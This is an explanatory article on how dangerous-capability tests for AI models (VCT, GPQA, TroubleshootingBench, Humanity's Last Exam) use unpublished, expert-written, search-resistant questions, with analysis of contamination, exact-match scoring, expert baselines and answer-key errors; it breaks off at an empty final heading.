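# Unpublished, expert-written and search-resistant questions in dangerous capability tests

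## What these questions are and the two problems they are meant to solve

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run these tests around the release of a new model, mostly for skills relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Many of the biology tests consist of written questions. A typical question describes a failed laboratory experiment, sometimes with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Specialists write the questions and decide which answers count as correct. The owner of the question set keeps it unpublished and tries to include only questions that a capable person outside the field cannot answer by searching the web.

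*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides tests for misuse into three methods. Automated assessments give a model fixed tasks and score the output with little human labour. In expert red-teaming, specialists converse with the model and try to get harmful help from it. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. Question sets are automated assessments, so an evaluator can run the same set on every new model and compare the scores. They are less realistic than the other methods because each question gets one answer, whereas someone working in a laboratory can try something, fail and ask again. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, concedes this limit for a virology test that his own organisation built.

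Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a recent practice. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 policy paper, contains an early call for developers to look for such capabilities during training and immediately afterwards. At the time, testers largely improvised by hand, and most question sets measured general ability. Developers now use test results to help decide on safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined the tests behind that decision and those of seven other developers. Automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's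 biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Developers, government institutes and non-profits all write such questions. OpenAI made one set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Meta made another with Frontier Design Group and outside experts, and reported on it in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute compares models with PhD holders on its own biology and chemistry sets, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Among the non-profits, SecureBio, a Boston group that works on pandemic prevention, has produced the best-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The VCT is a private test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the test's development, according to the forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

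The organization that writes a test need not run it. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, as Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI*, and those developers can run them in-house. SecureBio also does testing itself, and in April 2026 it had a week's access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ho and Berg argue for trusting outside testers more, because a developer has an incentive to under-report a capability that would bring it extra restrictions. But outside testers cannot see the model's training data.

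### Contamination

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may reproduce an answer from its training data, and the score then reflects recall. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Developers of the leading models seldom let outsiders inspect that data, so outsiders usually cannot check directly whether a model with a high score was trained on the test.

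Memorized answers can raise a model's score. Suppose a model can work out a fraction *p* of a test's questions unaided. Suppose also that it recalls from its training data the answers to a fraction *s* of the questions, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. If *p* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.2, the expected score is 0.40. A reader couldn't tell this model from one that works out 40% of the questions unaided by looking at the score alone, though the second model would be more useful to someone with a new problem.

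Learning a test's answers in training makes a model's score misleading, but learning the test's subject does not. A model that has learned virology from textbooks and papers has the capability that a virology test should detect, and it would do about as well on new questions of the same kind, whereas a model that has memorized the answer key would do worse.

Leading models did better on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than its makers had expected. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* attributes this to training data that strongly represent what virologists as a group believe, in pieces scattered across papers, online forums and patents. This would mean that the models had learned the subject rather than seen the test. SecureBio infers this from the scores and does not claim to have examined the training data, but the explanation is consistent with the fact that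 nobody had posted the questions online.

A model may have seen the source of a question in training without having seen the question itself. ProtocolQA, part of the public biology benchmark LAB-Bench, tests whether models can find errors that its writers introduced into published laboratory protocols. A model that saw the original protocol in training might spot the altered step by comparing it with the remembered text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built with this weakness in mind. It uses protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that, according to OpenAI, had not appeared on the web.

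Contamination can begin before a test is finished. SecureBio asked the specialists who wrote its questions not to use language models while drafting, partly because it worried that the assessment might end up training the models it was meant to test.

### The public-availability confound

Suppose now that a model has never met a question and still gives a correct, detailed and alarming answer. If the user could have found the same answer in ten minutes with a search engine, the model has saved some time and may have added nothing else. This is the public-availability confound: the possibility that a model's dangerous-looking answer is one the user could have found without it. (A confound, in experimental science, is some other factor that could account for a result.)

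What an evaluator wants to know about is uplift, the gain in a person's chance of success with the AI over the same person's chance with other available means:

uplift = P(success with the AI) − P(success with other available means)

A question score measures how often the model answers correctly, with no person involved and no task beyond the answer, so it is neither of these two probabilities. A model could score 90% on questions about a technique and provide almost no uplift, if a person with a web browser would have succeeded nearly as often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more broadly, defining "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. That definition leaves out the comparison with other means. The narrower sense is better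 here because the confound concerns that comparison.

The confound has mattered in this field from the start. Chan and colleagues recount a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, identified candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to acquire them. The exercise raised the question of AI-assisted bioterrorism, but it could not show what the same students would have found using only the internet. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND later compared groups with access to a model against groups with only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant gain from the models of the time.

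ProtocolQA also has this defect. Ho and Berg point out that a person with bad intentions can look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a model's success at finding the planted error measures. Replacing the items with new ones, made in secret from other published protocols, would remove any chance that the model had seen the test, but people could still find the correct protocols by searching.

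Test writers have responded by asking for things that are hard to look up, above all tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. SecureBio says this knowledge is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives more concrete criteria for the question set made with Gryphon Scientific. The set's tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, because answering them requires tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people who work on the subject. Its troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the protocol know.

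Written questions can test only some tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally do not capture bodily skills, such as the feel for handling cells that comes with months of practice. Specialists could put the rest into words if asked, and there may be more of it than they suppose. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, reports from his years leading SecureBio's AI group that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into legible form. So tacit knowledge is usually passed on unwritten, but someone may still have written it down.

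### Three features that do separate work

Dangerous capability tests often use questions that are expert-written, unpublished and search-resistant. These properties serve different purposes, and a test can have any one of them without the others.

Keeping a question unpublished guards against contamination, because a program that collects web pages for training cannot pick up a question that no page contains. OpenAI calls its Gryphon Scientific set "uncontaminated" because the partners created it in-house and never published it. Biology questions may also be kept private because a question and its answer key might instruct someone with bad intentions. The Frontier Model Forum held back a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats pending a review of that hazard.

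Search-resistant questions address the public-availability confound, the possibility that a model's correct answer contains only what a user could easily find online. A question is search-resistant if skilled non-specialists failed to answer it in a set time with web access. Question writers often call such questions "Google-proof". If a model answers one correctly, the non-specialists' failure is evidence that the model supplied something that is hard to find online. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched, for how long and with what tools.

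A question can be unpublished without being search-resistant, or the reverse. A company could write a hundred questions from an undergraduate textbook and keep them private, which would prevent contamination, but any student with a search engine could still answer most of them. *GPQA* (Rein, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) compiled graduate-level science questions and showed that, when tested, highly skilled non-experts mostly failed on them despite unrestricted web access. The dataset can be downloaded from New York University's archive, however, so anyone assembling training data has been able to copy it since.

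Experts contribute relevance, a defensible answer key and knowledge from lab work that was never on a web page, but expert authorship alone solves neither problem. An expert can still write a question that the first page of search results answers, or publish a good one. SecureBio describes VCT as covering the problems on which virologists think a person is most likely to fail without experienced guidance. Ho and Berg contrast this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, an earlier set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that often struck them as science-quiz questions. Experts also have a sense of what is hard to find, and SecureBio asked its writers for information that a biologist from a different field would not easily find even with a fairly serious literature review. Because that sense can be wrong, SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search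 and dropped the ones they could answer.

### From GPQA to VCT and its successors

GPQA, published in November 2023 with "Google-proof" in its title, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They were written for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check, rather than to test for danger. Questions that a clever non-expert cannot answer even with a browser suit this research well. Evaluators of biological risk later adopted search-resistant questions for a different reason, and GPQA's biology questions are now among the benchmarks they track.

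VCT, which appeared in 2025, combined search-resistant questions with restricted access and a subject directly relevant to misuse. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a team mainly from two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, developed it. Its 322 questions, most with an image, cover methods useful for both beneficial and harmful research. The writers left out a small amount of material they judged too hazardous. When VCT appeared, OpenAI was already using its unpublished question set from Gryphon Scientific.

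Later tests from SecureBio followed the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the basic methods of any molecular biology laboratory, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers a short list of especially worrying pathogens. World Class Biology tests expertise that only a handful of people have, and success on it often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for. None of the three is public.

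VCT is still used, but not always in the same form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full benchmark as 279 questions and excludes the 172 that require images, while SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 still gives 322. Two VCT scores may therefore be based on different questions.

Newer tests have also moved from questions to tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a model uses software tools to carry out steps such as designing DNA fragments or programming a laboratory robot, and a program checks the result. Written questions are still in use, and SecureBio announced in 2026 that a second version of VCT would soon follow.

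## How specialists write the questions and settle the answers

SecureBio began work on VCT by looking for people who had done the laboratory work themselves. Its staff emailed virologists and talked to dozens of them at an annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six on average. According to its guidance for contributors, SecureBio paid for every finished question and offered $200 for referring a colleague who then supplied at least five accepted questions.

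### From 500 submissions to 322 questions

Sixty-eight specialists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. According to Cai, the model gets the necessary information and must identify which of several factors the researcher should change and which are irrelevant.

Other specialists then reviewed and edited every question, checking the answer as well as the wording. The review was double-blind, so writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio describes each finished scenario as representing a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem. The review is a stronger check if reviewers wrote down their own answers before seeing the writer's, because a reviewer who reads the proposed answer first may judge only whether it is plausible.

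After non-experts had tested the questions with web searches, 322 remained, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. By then, more than a third of the submissions had been removed.

SecureBio also left out general molecular and cellular biology methods, as well as the small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. Its public account does not name the topics in that part, but it does say that AI models open to the public should hold back on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, such as detailed protocols for growing organisms of biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest levels of laboratory containment. The remaining questions cover standard techniques that virologists use every day for beneficial research. An evaluator therefore has to infer a model's skill with the most dangerous methods from its skill with related ones. That seems reasonable, since many troubleshooting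 problems must be common to both, but the score provides no direct evidence about the omitted material.

### Exact-match scoring

A model can take VCT by writing its own answers or by choosing from lists of statements. The list format is the recommended one. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and the model selects every statement it believes to be correct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the scoring rule as a formula:

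accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a model gets no credit for a question if it selects any wrong statement or misses any correct one.

Guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. A question with k statements allows 2ᵏ selections, or 2ᵏ − 1 if the model has to choose at least one statement. With that requirement, a blind guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right on the shortest questions, which have four statements, and a 1 in 1,023 chance on the longest, which have ten. The chance is 1 in 4 on an ordinary four-option question, such as those in GPQA, the graduate-level science set. Partial knowledge helps much more. A model that judges eight of ten statements correctly and guesses the other two at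 random will get the whole question right a quarter of the time.

The rule can also give low scores to people who know a lot. If a virologist has an 80% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all k statements in a question right is 0.8ᵏ. That is 41% for four statements, 21% for seven and 11% for ten. Someone who spots three of the four causes of a failed experiment would be a useful colleague but would score zero on that question.

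Automatic scoring can understate a model's ability. The VCT answer template uses a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied the sign into their replies, so the scoring program treated a clear selection as missing. The developers of Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), removed the sign before scoring. They counted any reply that did not match the key as wrong, including refusals, so a model can score low on VCT because it refuses questions it could answer correctly.

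### The expert baseline

A score of 40% means little without knowing what a competent person would score. SecureBio therefore had virologists take the test too. Each answered a subset of questions matched to the methods they said they knew best, and could use the internet. This favoured the virologists, because none had to answer questions about techniques outside their speciality. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model SecureBio reported on in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

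These two averages come from different sets of questions, since each virologist saw only part of the test. For a fairer comparison, SecureBio compared each model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist saw. o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% overall, ranked at the 81st percentile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, ranked at the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result. Several open-weight models have since scored above 50% on the text-only part of the test's second version, on which specialists scored 21.1%.

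When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in 2025, it used an earlier set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and reported an average human score of 40%. After outside reviewers, including SecureBio, asked for an update, OpenAI also ran the final 322-question version. OpenAI does not explain in the model card why the human average was nearly twice as high on the earlier set. A model that scored 35% would have been below the human average on the earlier set and well above it on the final one, so a claim that a model "exceeds experts" on SecureBio's virology questions should specify the version of the test.

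### Why the virologists scored 22%

Specialists failed more than three-quarters of the questions in their own speciality, partly because exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every statement is judged correctly. If a typical question has seven statements and the judgements are independent, the virologists' average of 22.1% corresponds to getting about 81% of the individual statements right, and o3's 43.8% corresponds to about 89%. The judgements are surely not independent, so these figures are rough, but they make the virologists look more knowledgeable and the model's lead look smaller than the headline scores do.

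SecureBio explains the low expert scores by saying that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying what several experts would agree on. A virologist knows the habits of one or two laboratories, while the answer key reflects agreement among a few people. On this view, individuals should be expected to score low on a test whose answers came from a group, and the models outscore them because their training data reflect what virologists as a group believe.

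Two of OpenAI's tests give this view some support, because OpenAI reported how experts did on them both individually and as a group.

| Test | Answer format | Specialists | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | List of statements, exact match | Virologists, each on their own field | 22.1% average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Short written answer | 19 scientists with PhDs | 42% median, 54% consensus |
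| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set | Multiple choice | Experts with PhDs | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |

On the tacit knowledge set, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, the experts' consensus answers scored higher than the 80th-percentile expert. Pooling the experts' answers would not have brought them closer to the answer key if the key were mostly arbitrary. Every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert but none beat the consensus, so whether a model counts as better than the experts depends on the baseline.

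ProtocolQA's writers planted the errors themselves, so they know which step is wrong. Even so, the median scientist with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience identified the fix less than half the time. Experts can therefore score low even when the writers are unusually well placed to know the answer.

The rival explanation is that some of VCT's questions are ambiguous or have the wrong key. A virologist who gives a better answer than the key, or reads the question in a different but legitimate way, gets no credit. Exact-match scoring makes this worse because one bad statement spoils the whole question. If reviewers let through a mistake in 2% of statements, about 13% of seven-statement questions would contain at least one. SecureBio observed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and wrote that this had prompted it to think about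 how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

The models' scores limit how bad the answer keys can be. o3 had no access to the key, and a blind guess is right at most once in 15 tries. o3 could not have matched the key on 43.8% of questions unless both reflected facts, or at least beliefs that virologists widely hold. This argument covers only the questions o3 got right. On the other 56%, either the model or the key could be wrong.

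Wrong keys are also unlikely to explain the gap between models and people. Suppose that 18% of VCT's keys were wrong and that nobody ever matched a wrong key. On the remaining questions, o3 would have scored about 53% and the virologists about 27%, which is the same ratio as before. Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem. When a scenario omits a detail, a virologist may fill it in from their own laboratory's practice, while a model may fill it in with whatever is most common in the literature, which is more likely to be what the question writer had in mind. Some of the model's lead could then come from being better at guessing the intended reading. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from the published scores. The comparison between models and virologists is therefore more reliable than either score alone, but badly written questions could still distort it.

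### Errors in other expert-written sets

Outsiders cannot audit VCT's answers because SecureBio does not publish the questions. They have audited public question sets that specialists wrote in similar ways and found widely differing error rates.

GPQA has held up well under expert review. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant fields agreed with GPQA's key on 65% of the questions, or 74% after setting aside cases in which the experts recognised a mistake in hindsight. Researchers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts recheck this subset, and the experts marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable. Even a small error rate matters once models score highly.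 The best score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to missing about seven questions. Those need not be the seven that experts marked as unreliable, but the test can no longer reliably distinguish the best models.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has done worse. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published it in January 2025 as a set of extremely hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) required questions to have unambiguous answers that a quick internet search would not find. Like SecureBio, they excluded some hazardous content, in their case anything related to weapons of mass destruction. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions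 while testing an agent on them (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post). It then reviewed those questions using human checking and AI analysis, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

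The 29% may be too high, because an answer that conflicts with the literature is not necessarily wrong. The exam's rules allowed questions based on unpublished research, which a literature search cannot confirm. The organisers later estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 15% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if a single reviewer's objection was enough to count. The error rate therefore depends partly on how many specialists have to object before a question counts as faulty. VCT's baseline has the same difficulty, since one specialist's answer often differs from what several would say.

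Biology seems to be prone to plain mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic correction of the exam, found that 97% of the defects in biology and medicine answers were simply incorrect answers, compared with 71% in chemistry. In one question, the answer key placed the damage that causes a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible.

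A test's owner may also not know how many errors it contains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. A later audit led Epoch to correct errors in 42% of the problems, according to backlist's news aggregator entry *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed broadly similar. Virologists can't check much of their unwritten laboratory knowledge the way mathematicians check a proof, so there is little reason to expect a virology test to start out with fewer errors.

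VCT's process was more careful than that of Humanity's Last Exam in at least one respect, because all its questions were in one field and its reviewers edited them as well as passing or failing them. The 18% and 29% figures therefore don't apply directly to VCT. But the features that make its questions useful also make its answer key hard to check. If no paper contains the answer to a question, the only way to check it is to ask more virologists.

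### Why a filter for hard questions keeps the faulty ones

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it. Contributors could win up to $5,000 for a question, so they had reason to keep trying. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went to human review. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter almost every time, because a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong.

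The effect on the final set can be large. Let f be the share of drafts with a wrong key, and let p be the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of faulty questions among those that pass is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

If 3% of drafts are faulty (f = 0.03) and models correctly answer 84% of the sound ones (p = 0.84), about 19% of drafts get through, roughly the share in Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty questions then make up 16% of those that get through. Human reviewers must have later removed some of these, so the organisers' estimate of about 15% disagreement suggests that more than 3% of the drafts were faulty or that the reviewers missed many errors.

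SecureBio filtered VCT by web search instead, but the same logic applies. If a question's answer key is wrong, a searcher who finds the right answer appears to have failed, and the question stays in. Errors should be less concentrated in VCT, though, because it lost a little over a third of its submissions to all causes, while more than 80% of attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam failed the first step.

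GPQA Diamond guards against this by requiring two experts to reach the keyed answer independently, which rarely happens when the key is wrong. VCT could hardly use that rule. If two virologists each had a 22% chance of matching the key on any question, both would match it on only about 5% of questions, or 16 out of 322. More would pass in practice, since some questions are easier than others, but the test would still shrink drastically. The rule also selects questions that experts answered correctly, so the experts' score on them no longer measures how hard they are. The 65% expert score often quoted beside GPQA Diamond results comes from the wider GPQA set, so it is not directly comparable with a model's Diamond score.

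A less laborious remedy is to use models' results to pick out suspicious questions and have people check those. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at whether the models that do well on the rest of a test also do well on a given question, since a wrong answer key tends to break that link. It flagged 50 questions for an expert, who found 16 invalid ones that an earlier clean-up of the same benchmarks had missed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a simpler rule and reviews every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other parts of the exam.

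When every model gives the same wrong answer to a question, the answer key may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong, and it treats agreement among the models against the key as the sign of a possibly defective question. In one example, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the key said to check the pulse. No clinician had judged which answer was right, so the study recommends these questions for review and does not call them errors. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the key is correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical model from educational testing to 165 GPQA Diamond questions and flagged six on which weak models answered almost at random while strong models converged on the same wrong option. GPQA's writers had designed their wrong options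 to attract capable people without the right expertise, so a well-designed wrong option can produce the same pattern as a wrong key. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text and can share a misconception.

The consistent disagreements that SecureBio noticed between the models and the answer key are a reason to recheck those answers, but they don't show which is right. SecureBio could show new virologists both answers side by side without saying which is which. If the virologists preferred the models' answer, the key would need correcting.

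### TroubleshootingBench

To build TroubleshootingBench in 2025, OpenAI asked scientists with a PhD in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had personally used in the laboratory, with precise steps, equipment and reagents. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientist then wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a subtle or realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample, and describing the failed result. After independent expert review, the set contained 52 protocols and 156 questions. The model writes an answer of a few words to each question.

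VCT and TroubleshootingBench have opposite weaknesses. VCT's scenarios come from real laboratory work, but its answer key is a diagnosis, and virologists can misdiagnose a failure. The writer of a TroubleshootingBench question chose the mistake, so they know what it is, but they may never have seen the failure it would cause. Another mistake could produce the same failure, so a model could give a fair answer that differs from the key. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) criticizes some other expert-written biology sets because the changes experts think plausible may differ from those people make in real workflows. The same could be true of mistakes that experts invent.

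The claim that the protocols are not available online relies largely on the word of the scientists who supplied them. Altering several steps of a published protocol produces a new document, but a model could still have learned the unaltered steps from the original. The risk is smaller than with ProtocolQA, whose source protocols are all public.

Only twelve experts took the test for comparison. They had PhDs and were independent of the question writers, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. That figure depends on roughly the third-best score, so one unusually strong or careless participant could shift it by several points. In 2025 every model that OpenAI tested fell below the threshold, with o3 the closest. But o3 had beaten 94% of the virologists on VCT, so two tests of laboratory troubleshooting gave opposite results on whether the same model had reached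 expert level. OpenAI's choice of a strong expert as its baseline does not explain this, because a model that beats 94% of experts also clears an 80th-percentile bar. The tests differ in other ways, including answer format and subjects, and the published scores do not show which of these matters.

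## How search resistance is tested and how long it lasts

An expert who writes a test question can't easily judge whether an outsider could find the answer online, because the expert already knows which words to search for. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, therefore paid outsiders to look for the answers.

### GPQA's searchers

Three people who had PhDs in other fields, or were working towards them, attempted each question. They could use the whole web apart from AI assistants, and they earned large bonuses for correct answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, they spent over 30 minutes on a question on average and scored 34%. Specialists in the question's field scored 65%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%.

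The searchers' 34% and the specialists' 65% were measured on all the questions that Rein and colleagues collected, before they removed any. Some websites give both figures for GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset, as Artificial Analysis does on its Diamond page. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond, which includes a question only if at most one of the three searchers answered it correctly, so their average cannot exceed 33.3%. The expected score from guessing is 25% on every version, since the number of options never changes.

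The searchers scored 34%, only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. If they either found the answer or guessed at random, they found it about 12% of the time, because 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. On the same assumption, the specialists knew or worked out the answer about 53% of the time. The searchers may have found somewhat more than 12% of the answers, because the question writers chose wrong options that would tempt capable outsiders, and a tempted searcher does worse than one who guesses.

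### How reliable three searchers are

Rein and colleagues kept a question in Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. It also had to be a question that "no more than one out of three non-experts answered correctly", according to Vals AI, which tests language models.

Three searchers are a small sample, so luck decides many cases. If each searcher independently answers a question correctly with probability *q*, the chance that at most one of the three is right is

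P(pass) = (1 − *q*)³ + 3*q*(1 − *q*)².

If each of three searchers has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 6.4% chance that all three fail and a 28.8% chance that exactly one succeeds. The question therefore passes the filter 35% of the time, even though most capable outsiders could answer it. If nobody can find the answer and all three searchers guess, at least two guess correctly 16% of the time, and the filter removes a question it should have kept.

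More searchers would reduce the first kind of mistake. The table compares GPQA's rule with a stricter one that uses six searchers and allows at most two correct answers.

| Chance that each searcher is right | Passes with three searchers | Passes with six searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 84% | 83% |
| 40% | 65% | 54% |
| 60% | 35% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% |

Using six searchers instead of three would have kept almost as many of the good questions and half as many of the 60% ones. But GPQA paid its experts almost $100 an hour, and at that rate three more searchers working for 35 minutes each would have added about $175 a question. Over the 448 questions in the main set, that is nearly $80,000 on top of the roughly $120,000 GPQA cost to make.

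How many findable questions remain in Diamond depends on how many the original collection contained. Suppose it contained only findable questions, which searchers answer correctly 60% of the time, and questions on which they can only guess. The searchers' actual average of 34% would then imply that 26% of the questions were findable, and the filter would have cut that share to about 13%. The real collection must have been more varied, so this is only a rough estimate.

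The filter also distorts any score that the same searchers receive afterwards. When nobody can find the answers, three guessers average 25%. On the questions that pass the filter, the same guessers average only 17%, because the filter removes every question that two or more of them guessed correctly. New searchers would still average 25%, so an unbiased score for outsiders on a filtered set has to come from people who took no part in the filtering.

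### VCT's search test

SecureBio announced VCT without stating how many non-experts tried each question in its own search test, how long they had or what they scored. Ho and Berg describe the questions only as meant to be impossible to find on the internet.

The strictness of the filter depends on how many people tried each question and how many correct answers were enough to remove it. If one person tried each question, a question that searchers answer correctly 60% of the time would have a 40% chance of surviving. If three people tried it and one correct answer was enough to remove it, that chance would fall to about 6%. SecureBio's description fits either procedure.

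The answer format also affects which questions count as search-resistant. If the searchers worked under VCT's exact-match rule, someone who found the main cause of a failed experiment online but misjudged one minor statement would have failed, and the question would have stayed in. Yet that search would have given a person in a laboratory most of the help they needed. If the searchers wrote their answers freely, SecureBio had to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, and a lenient standard would have removed more questions.

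The virologists' average score of 22.1% is some indirect evidence that VCT answers are hard to find by searching. They had internet access and knew the vocabulary and the literature, so non-virologists using the same search engine would presumably have done no better. The score supports search resistance only to the extent that the questions and answer keys are sound.

Images probably also make questions harder to search for. Pasting a question's text into a search engine is easier than finding a match for a question writer's photograph of their own failed cell culture. Beam's developers tested only VCT's text questions, so their comparison with other open models covers the part of the test where an ordinary search is most likely to work.

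*Beam Model Technical Report* describes expert writing and review for VCT's second version, released in July 2026, but mentions no new search test. This is only weak evidence that none was done, because the report comes from a user of the test, not its makers. If SecureBio did not repeat the searches, the search-resistance label on questions kept from the first version dates from 2025 or earlier.

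### Skill, time, sources and date

A search test shows that particular people failed to find an answer within a particular time, using the sources they could reach that day. Different people, more time or different sources could change the result.

SecureBio's standard for its writers is that a biologist from another field should not easily find the answer. This is demanding because a biologist can read a virology paper and knows what a plaque assay is (a way of counting infectious virus particles). GPQA's outsiders, by contrast, could be physicists facing a biology question. Molecular biologists may be able to find answers that physicists cannot, and someone trying to misuse virology could well have a background in a neighbouring field.

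GPQA's searchers spent about half an hour on each question, while someone with a serious project might have weeks. If every further half-hour had the same 12% chance of success as the first, searchers would find 64% of the answers in four hours. That estimate is probably too high, because people try their best ideas first and some answers may not be on any page. Still, a failed half-hour search is weak evidence that a determined searcher would fail.

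*SciExplore* (2026) also found that AI agents that searched more often were significantly more accurate on scientific search tasks. One system that averaged fewer than two searches per question did poorly, and "deep research" agents, which run many searches before answering, did best. The study compared different systems, so those that searched more may have been more accurate for other reasons.

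Searchers also differ in which sources they can reach. A university researcher can open journal articles that others would have to pay for. Some searchers can also ask other people, which OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions are meant to require, but hardly anyone would track down a paper's authors in half an hour.

Finally, a question can lose its search resistance when someone publishes new material on its subject. For example, a laboratory may post a troubleshooting guide a month after the searchers gave up, making the answer easy to find. Keeping the question private does not prevent this.

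### Searching with AI

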